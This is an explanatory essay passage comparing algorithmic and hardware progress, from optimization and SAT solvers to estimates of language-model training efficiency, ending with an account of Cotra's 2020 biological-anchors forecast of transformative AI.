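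### The 43,000-fold example

A famous measurement of software progress comes from linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when resources are limited. A furniture maker with fixed amounts of wood and labour could use it to decide how many chairs and tables to make for the most profit. In 2010 the US president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported an example from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimization. Solving a production-planning model would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which was about 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

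Over fifteen years, a factor of 1,000 means a doubling every 18 months, the rate expected from Moore's Law. A factor of 43,000 means a doubling slightly more often than once a year, so for this model, at least, software did not lag behind hardware.

The advisers concluded that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. The Atlantic Council's *A World Run on Algorithms* (2013) repeats their example as evidence that algorithms in general had far outpaced Moore's Law, and the programmer brianpeiris quotes it under the title *Algorithms Rule Performance*, which makes the same general claim. But the example covers only one model, and Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose it because the speed-up was large. She also cites figures from Robert Bixby, who helped develop the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. In one class of linear programs, software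 brought a 3,300-fold gain and hardware a 1,600-fold one, but software then improved little between 2004 and 2011.

Researchers have better data on mixed-integer programming, a harder form of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers. An airline, for example, cannot fly 2.6 aircraft on a route, and rounding to 2 or 3 may ruin the rest of the plan. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that software improvements alone made solvers for these problems 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. It puts the hardware speedup between 1993 and 2015 at about 570,000-fold.

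| Comparison | Gain from software | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning model, 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Bixby's class of linear programs, before 2004 | 3,300-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Mixed-integer solvers, from 1991 (software) or 1993 (hardware) to 2015 | 780,000-fold | 570,000-fold |

Software appears to have gained more than hardware in all three rows, but the periods in the last row differ by two years. Software's 780,000-fold gain over 24 years is a doubling about every 15 months, while hardware's 570,000-fold gain over 22 years is a doubling about every 14, so hardware improved very slightly faster.

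*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar rate for successive versions of CPLEX and Gurobi on fixed hardware. Their speed on 1,892 mixed-integer problems doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The true improvement was probably larger, because the test cut off any run that went on too long, which made the early, slow versions look faster than they were. Progress continued after that, but the later figures are harder to interpret because they combine gains from algorithms and hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports combined speed-ups of between a thousand and a million times since the early 2000s.

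Some of the gains needed no new mathematics. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one version of the software that ran almost ten times faster than the previous one. Its developers had been "mining" a backlog of theory, including cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones, so the solver has less to search. The mathematician Ralph Gomory had devised an important kind of cutting plane in the 1950s, but it took decades for anyone to make them work well in a commercial solver.

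### Old programs on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) on new machines and new solvers on old machines. A SAT problem consists of conditions on yes-or-no variables, and the solver has to find out whether any combination of answers meets them all. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations.

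Solvers of the early 1990s guessed the value of one variable at a time and went back when they hit a contradiction. Later solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a condition that forbids that combination, so they do not repeat it elsewhere in the search.

Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on the same 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. They ran all six on both a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and a 2019 computer with a Xeon.

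| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, while old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. Over two decades, better software therefore helped at least as much as better hardware. The hardware progress made almost no difference to the solver Grasp.

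The averages also show why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Some of the extra gain may come from how difficulty happened to vary within the set, but as in chess, no single percentage can describe hardware's share.

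Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give different results. They used only solvers that run on a single processor, so their results leave out the gains from parallel processing on new hardware. However, programmers had tuned the newer solvers for newer machines, which put those solvers at a disadvantage on the 1999 computer. Experiments like this are also difficult to set up. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, a well-known solver, would not run on any recent operating system.

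### Grace's other domains

Grace's 2013 report, which supplied most of the chess figures, covered five other areas: SAT, the game of Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, and a group of optimization problems that includes mixed-integer programming. She also looked at machine learning. She mostly collected results that others had published. Where a competition had used the same computers from year to year, the improvement came from software. Elsewhere she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement.

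She concluded that algorithmic gains had been 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. If these gains are counted in doublings, then while hardware became about 1,000 times faster (ten doublings), algorithms would have added another five to ten doublings, a gain of between 32 and about 1,000 times.

The evidence from individual areas is less clear than that range suggests. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is one step on the game's handicap scale), and hardware probably accounted for about half of the improvement. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set the records had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, and Grace could not separate the causes. In physics simulations, hardware and software contributed about equally, according to a report written to win support for such simulations.

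AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's overall figure "with low confidence" and notes that nobody has updated it for developments since 2013. But the solver and SAT comparisons broadly agree with it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews work on several areas of computing and also describes algorithmic advances as on a par with advances in hardware.

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests a reason why two such different things improve at surprisingly similar rates. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which take too much computation to try on existing computers. As hardware improves, researchers can test more of them, and some turn out to work. If Hanson is right, software can't fall very far behind hardware in areas where ideas are easy to test, but it can't keep up its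 pace for long if hardware stalls.

### A survey of 113 families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) criticised the president's advisers for relying on a single example, and tried to find out what is typical. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

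They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. One example is the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. The first method, from 1977, added up every possible run separately, which takes about n³ steps. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the list once, keeping a running total and starting again from zero whenever the total becomes negative, so it needs only about n steps. This is a million-fold improvement for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion-fold improvement for a list of a million.

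Since the gain depends on n, Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms with hardware at several values of n. For hardware, they used results from a standard test of processor speed, covering 1978 to 2017.

| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved, even on large problems. Some already had the best possible method, while others remained intractable or had perhaps received little attention. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a method that is practical on large problems replaced one whose steps grow exponentially. Algorithms improved in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. The typical family lagged behind hardware until the problem size,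 n, reached about a trillion.

The survey is the best evidence that software lags behind hardware in many cases. At ordinary sizes, most of the problems it covered gained more from faster chips than from better algorithms. The advisers were wrong to treat linear programming as typical, but their phrase "in many areas" is defensible for very large problems.

Worst-case measures can miss practical progress. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because both are impractical on large problems in the worst case. SAT solvers still take exponential time in the worst case, so this measure would miss most of what Fichte and colleagues found. Worst-case measures can also overstate progress. The ellipsoid method for linear programming has an excellent worst-case guarantee, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that no implementation has performed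 satisfactorily in practice. Sherry and Thompson checked whether newer algorithms require extra work that their measure ignores. In the 65% of families where they could count the steps, they found almost no sign of this.

### Which problems get measured

People tend to measure problems they have studied thoroughly, and they often hear about a field's progress because it has been fast. Grace therefore advises treating many of her figures as optimistic. She trusts competitions planned in advance more than examples picked afterwards.

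Estimates of how fast SAT solvers have improved differ widely. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, chose a set of problems to illustrate the improvement. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, which is about 180,000 times faster. He did not make clear how much of that gain came from newer computers. Grace's own comparison used 189 problems that organisers had set in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, solving them took 19% less time each year, a rate that would make solvers a little over four times faster after seven years. The periods are different, but much of a gap that wide must come from the choice of problems. Even Marques-Silva's set included one problem that no solver could finish within the time limit in either 1994 or 2001.

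Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by letting textbook authors choose the problems. But algorithms textbooks usually include only problems that people can state exactly and know at least one way to solve. Their survey also leaves out approximate methods, which excludes nearly all of AI.

Lanier can make a stronger version of the same objection. He wrote in 2001 that the distinction between hardware and software was not quite the right one. He thought systems improve quickly only if their interfaces with their surroundings are simple. A solver has about the simplest interface possible, since it takes in a list of numbers and conditions and returns an answer, so he would expect solvers to improve quickly. An operating system, by contrast, has to cope with thousands of devices, programs and users. Lanier had worked on surgical simulation, and said it took 18 years and 5,000 patients to bring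 the first simulator to the point where anyone could test it usefully. The best evidence against him is speech recognition, which he agreed had improved even though it has to deal with accents, noise and bad microphones.

### Efficiency and new abilities

The claim that software lags behind hardware is false as a general statement about efficiency. It holds for many textbook problems at ordinary sizes, but not for SAT, mixed-integer programming or the largest data sets. These measurements cannot be used to answer Allen's separate question about new abilities. Measuring efficiency means comparing the computation that two programs need for the same result, which is impossible if no program can produce that result.

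Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman separated the two questions in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They found that software improvements often raised AI performance more than hardware improvements did, which is the opposite of a lag. But they thought missing ideas were probably holding AI back. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown about a billion-fold and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year may achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

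The machine-learning part of Grace's report seemed to support them. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that most language and vision software had levelled off well below human ability, and that further gains were extremely slow. His example was programs that extract facts from news stories. One graduate student's program got about 40% of its facts right in 1979, and 35 years later the best systems got around 65% right, although he warned that the two figures were not comparable.

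But the same part of the report describes a case in which ability jumped once people had enough computing power to run an old idea at scale. In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest to about 15%, when other entrants were at about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had developed the kind of neural network they used, told a colleague of Grace's that the method was old. The team had written a very efficient version for graphics chips, trained it on a large data set in about a week, and spent eight months trying out improvements.

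Efficiency is therefore connected to new abilities, though it does not measure them. Greater efficiency can let researchers find out what an existing method can do, but it does not help if the method is wrong for the task. Someone who uses efficiency figures to forecast AGI assumes that the right kind of method already exists.

Sandberg and Shulman also worked out what would follow if software did not keep up with hardware. Hardware would go on improving while researchers looked for the missing idea. When they found it, computers would be far more powerful than a single human-level AI needed, so people could immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. AI would then arrive later than the hardware trend suggests, but more suddenly and with less warning.

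## Efficiency gains in training language models

The comparisons of solvers and textbook algorithms leave out neural networks. Nobody can work out on paper how many operations a network will need to learn a task, so researchers have to train networks and count. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained several image networks developed after AlexNet, which Hinton's team had entered in the 2012 image contest. They found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, faster than the doubling about every two years under Moore's Law.

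Language models are harder to compare because the published ones differ in size and in how much text they were trained on, and an old and a new model rarely perform equally well. Researchers therefore estimate the result of such a comparison instead of measuring it directly.

### Fitting a scaling law

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others at the research institute Epoch AI and at MIT published in 2024. They measured each model by its log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next piece of text (lower is better). In an invented example, a 2016 model reaches a log-perplexity of 3.5 with 8 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute, and a 2018 model reaches the same figure with 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed has halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

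To get such a figure without matching pairs, the Epoch team used a scaling law, a formula for how the error falls as developers enlarge the model and its training text:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the formula also relates error to compute.

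The team added dates to the formula by assuming that better methods make every parameter and every word of training text more effective each year, at a constant rate. If parameters become 20% more effective in a year, a model with 1 billion of them counts as one with 1.2 billion by the previous year's standards. The team then looked for the rates that best explained the scores of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023.

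In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given log-perplexity halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3× a year. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar middle value with a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

At that rate, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so larger training runs contributed more than better algorithms did. The team also compared pairs of models and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in log-perplexity to compute.

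The researchers did not observe a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their data. Models also grew as methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate with any statistical fit. The method also counts better training text as algorithmic progress, because better text and better algorithms can both help a model learn more from each word, and the method can't separate the two.

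The economist Parker Whitfill raised a more damaging objection, which Ho relays in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, though they plainly don't. The fit therefore overstates the effect of compute if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, and understates it if the most efficient laboratories are short of compute. Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his team's estimate.

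### Why later estimates run from 3× to 60×

The 2024 study covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. It left out post-training, the further training that draws out or adds particular abilities, such as working through a mathematics problem in steps. Three later studies used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so they capture some of the gains from post-training.

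Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated a factor of about 3 in *The Price of Progress*, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Gain per year |
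|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining a model to a given log-perplexity, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training a model to a given combined benchmark score | About 6×, range 1× to 50× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model that gets a given benchmark score, 2024–2025 | About 3× |
| MIRI | Matching a benchmark score that someone has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

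To get the 6× figure, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much extra compute increases ability when methods stay the same from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, assuming that the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed only in compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points of ability. Leading models gained about 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. To gain 0.297 points from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, which is about 6×.

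That estimate depends heavily on the 0.168-point gain from extra compute. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, extra compute added only 0.12 points, which raises the estimate to 20×. In LLaMA 2 it added 0.20, which lowers the estimate to 4×. The estimate rises when compute helps less because it then takes more compute to match a given improvement in methods. Three families with four models each are limited evidence for choosing between these figures.

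The 3× in *The Price of Progress* is the yearly fall in the cost of running a finished model, not of training one, so it does not independently confirm the first study. The price of getting a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by 5× to 10× a year, partly because of competition between sellers. To remove that effect, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the chips. It then divides by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves about 3× a year.

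MIRI's estimate is so much higher mainly because it measures catching up. It is based on a trend line through the models that used the least training compute of any yet to reach some level of ability. A developer that is catching up can copy from existing models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a larger model that already exists, and a laboratory trying to reach an ability for the first time has none to copy. A high catch-up rate is therefore better evidence of how soon others can reproduce an ability with little compute than of how fast the best systems improve.

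Trend lines fitted to a few record-setting models are also unstable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. MIRI's range does not come from a chance comparison like this, but its author's considered guess was 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2× and 200×.

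In February 2026, Ho's best guess for the rate of software progress, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He was suspicious of this estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, even though the two models' designs are not very different.

### Taking a Transformer apart

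If methods really improved thousands of times over, it should be possible to identify which ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for the 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher replaces one modern component of a model with an older one and measures how much more compute the model then needs. They tested a Transformer, the kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It had only 3.6 million parameters, and every version had to reach a log-perplexity of 5.3.

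| Component | Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which determines how strongly each unit responds | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding, which tells the network where each word stands | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalization, which keeps signals in a workable range | After each layer's main step to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
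| Schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | Several compared | Under 1.05× |

None of the components tested individually improves efficiency by even a factor of two, and we can't simply multiply their separate effects. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components at once, the separate results predicted a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T. An old component does worse in a new network partly because it doesn't fit the other components, so testing components one at a time exaggerates their faults.

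The Transformer came before all of these changes. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer can look directly at every earlier piece of the passage. In the small-scale ablation tests, all the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer together made training 7.9× more efficient. The researchers then included generous estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3× for better training text, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined gain was about 76×, which is smaller than 22,000× by a factor of 290.

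### Gains that grow with the computer

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing factor is real but appears only in large models, though it could instead be an error in the original estimate. To test their explanation, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly each improved with more compute.

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's error above the unavoidable minimum by about 19%, and the LSTM's by about 14%. This small difference compounds as compute grows. At one level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower level, which both could reach only with more training, it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

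The smaller improvements, by contrast, had little effect on how fast models improved with compute. A Transformer with the older components was slightly worse at every size but improved at nearly the same rate as the modern one. The choice of optimizer made no difference to the rate.

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. With 100 times the compute, their formula makes the model about 29 times larger but gives it only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that model and text should grow equally, so both should be ten times larger, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The old advice does little harm in small training runs, which helps to explain why it lasted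 two years, but it wastes more compute as the runs grow.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, and got these savings relative to an LSTM:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer,
- 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction,
- 2.6× from all the improvements that do not depend on scale.

The efficiency gains multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Measured in doublings, the Transformer supplied 72% of the total gain and the Chinchilla correction another 16%. Two changes therefore produced 88% of the gain, whereas many forecasters had imagined a steady stream of inventions.

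The researchers say this leaves only a 6.5-fold gap to explain. But they treat 22,000× as the gain from 2012 to 2023, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculated it for 2014 to 2023. If the compute required halves every eight months, the gain over the longer period would be over 90,000×, and the gap would be about 28-fold.

A bigger worry is how far the curves are extrapolated. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies five powers of ten beyond the data. If the difference between the two slopes is off by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curves match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Ho, using an earlier version of the paper, got a total of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly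 anyone has done the same for LSTMs. I would put little weight on the exact figure of 3,360×. The finding that the gap widens with compute is much safer, because it appears within the measured range.

At small budgets, the same curves give a much slower rate of progress. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better algorithms at only about 20×. They compare this with 32× for ten years of Moore's Law, which assumes a doubling every two years and puts software behind hardware at this scale. At Epoch AI's figure of 30% a year for growth in operations per dollar, ten years of hardware progress comes to about 14×, slightly less than the gain from algorithms.

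Sherry and Thompson had found something similar for textbook algorithms, where the gain from a better method depends on the size of the problem. Suppose a laboratory adopted the Transformer for its language models in 2018 and then bought more compute every year without changing its methods. Each new model would beat an LSTM trained with the same amount of compute by a wider margin than the last, so an analyst who used the LSTM as a baseline would report steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues work out a case like this for a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2× that of ordinary Transformers.

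Part of what looks like software progress comes from buying larger computers. The invention was real, but most of its benefit came later, as budgets grew. The Epoch team's method could in principle separate software progress from the effect of larger computers, because it would find no progress if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute. In practice this is difficult because nearly all the later models were also larger. The team tested formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

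*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, makes the same distinction between individual inventions. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help small models little or even make them worse. Josephson's group at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together saved about 3.5×, whereas he estimates that the Transformer saves 10× to 50× in large models. One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5× is not strictly a saving in FLOP.

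Josephson's best example of a compute-dependent advance is multi-query attention, which reduces a Transformer's memory use. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. It was later used in several larger models, which were short of memory. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical efficiency gain. But nearly all the ones he found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so his estimate is close to a claim about a single invention.

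If the largest gains appear only at scale, researchers with little computing power may discard a good idea because it fails in their small tests. That strengthens Robin Hanson's suggestion that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware because better hardware lets people try more algorithms. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top-end chips.

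### Data, engineering and double counting

Scale cannot fully explain the gains in efficiency. In February 2026 Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale did. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, text written by other models, and material from paid experts. Ho was not sure that either explanation fit the numbers.

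*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author says they have no experience training language models, tries to sort the gains by kind. It estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably amount to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Separate categories include better data; methods that let a model handle long documents, which the author considers important but cannot quantify; and engineering that speeds up training on the same chips.

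Engineering gains have a ceiling, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys many more, and the connections between them cut this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may well call that a 1.5× improvement. But anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would count the same gain twice by adding this improvement.

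The essay uses this to question a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress had reached about 4× a year by 2025. Over seven years that would be a factor of 16,000, which the author does not find credible. But Amodei was describing the current rate, and he put the 2020 rate at about 1.68×, so the seven-year total may be much smaller.

A comment below the essay makes the stronger objection that Gundlach and colleagues never tested dozens of the field's innovations, including many published since 2023 by DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the paper's researchers replied that these fall outside the period the team set out to explain. That is a fair defence, but it means the results cannot show how fast algorithms are improving now.

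As a check, the author compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small language model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs about $73 seven years later, nearly 600 times less. The author roughly divides this gain into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but the total itself comes from the training costs. After removing hardware, about 100× remains, or 1.9× a year. Software improved faster than hardware even at the modest scale of GPT-2, though less than half of the gain, counted in doublings, came from better learning algorithms.

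### One year, factor by factor

We can put growth rates into the effective-compute identity from the first section. Epoch AI estimates that hardware operations per dollar grow about 1.3× a year. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows 4 to 5× a year, and we use 5× here. For algorithms, we use the original study's estimate of 3× a year.

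If compute grows 5× in a year and each dollar buys 1.3× as much of it, spending must grow by 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8×. A laboratory that paid $100 million for last year's training run would pay about $385 million for this year's.

| Factor | Growth in one year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 3.8× | 1.9 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× | 0.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.6 |
| Effective compute | 15× | 3.9 |

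At these rates, software improves much faster than hardware performance per dollar, the reverse of what Lanier and Kurzweil believed about software in general. But it improves more slowly than physical compute, whose 5× growth comes mostly from larger budgets.

The ranking of spending, algorithms and hardware by growth rate is uncertain. If training compute grows by 4.1× a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues still use in the latest revision of their paper, spending grows by about 3.2× and algorithms improve almost as fast. At Ho's guess of 10× a year, algorithms improve faster than both spending and hardware. At the 30% a year that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for learning algorithms alone, they only match hardware. The compute figure may also be out of date, since Ho remarked that training compute had grown little in the year before February 2026.

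Scale dependence matters most if budgets stop growing. Effective compute would then grow 3.9× a year (1.3 × 3) from better chips and better algorithms, but only if the 3× continued without the larger training runs that accompanied it. If most of the 3× came from running the Transformer at larger and larger scale, and only the 30% a year is independent of scale, effective compute would grow about 1.7× a year (1.3 × 1.3). Better data could raise that figure, but nobody has measured by how much.

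## A 2020 forecast built on hardware and software rates

To predict when AI will arrive from growth rates for effective compute, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute is enough. Kurzweil had used estimates of the brain's computing power for this. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed forecast of the same kind, usually called "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors". It became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s, although she released it as a draft. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the numbers were in flux and asked readers not to share the forecast's main graphs on social media.

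Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She narrowed this to a single trained model that would have such an effect if people ran many copies of it. In a 2022 summary on which Cotra gave feedback, Epoch AI quotes her as asking in what year the compute to train such a model might "become attainable for an AI development project". Her date is therefore the year someone could afford the training run, and the model itself would come somewhat later.

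To find that year, she estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how fast the amount of compute a developer could afford would grow. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required compute.

### Estimating the requirement from biology

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra started from the human brain, which at least shows that general intelligence is possible. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six answers.

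| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
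| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied a good chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would already be transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each did, on average, as much computation as a nematode worm.

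The three horizon anchors have 65% of the weight between them. They use this formula:

training compute = operations per subjective second × number of training examples × horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. Cotra assumed that the model would do roughly as many operations per subjective second as the brain does per second. She inferred its number of parameters from the ratio of operations per subjective second to parameters in existing neural networks, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size would need.

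The horizon length is how long the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be months for a model learning to run a company, because a plan can take that long to succeed or fail. Each example would then take millions of times as much computation. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

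### The three rates

For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image networks. She didn't study Grace's report on six domains in detail, but her colleague Paul Christiano thought its results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra settled on a halving time of two to three years.

She had two reasons for this. Researchers could directly improve image classification, which has a clear score, but nobody can directly improve the training of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, so progress in one might not halve the total. But Hernandez and Brown had found faster gains for some Transformers and for some systems that learn by trial and error, which was evidence for a faster rate. Cotra expected many readers to change her figure. She wrote that, of the four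 parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

For hardware, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

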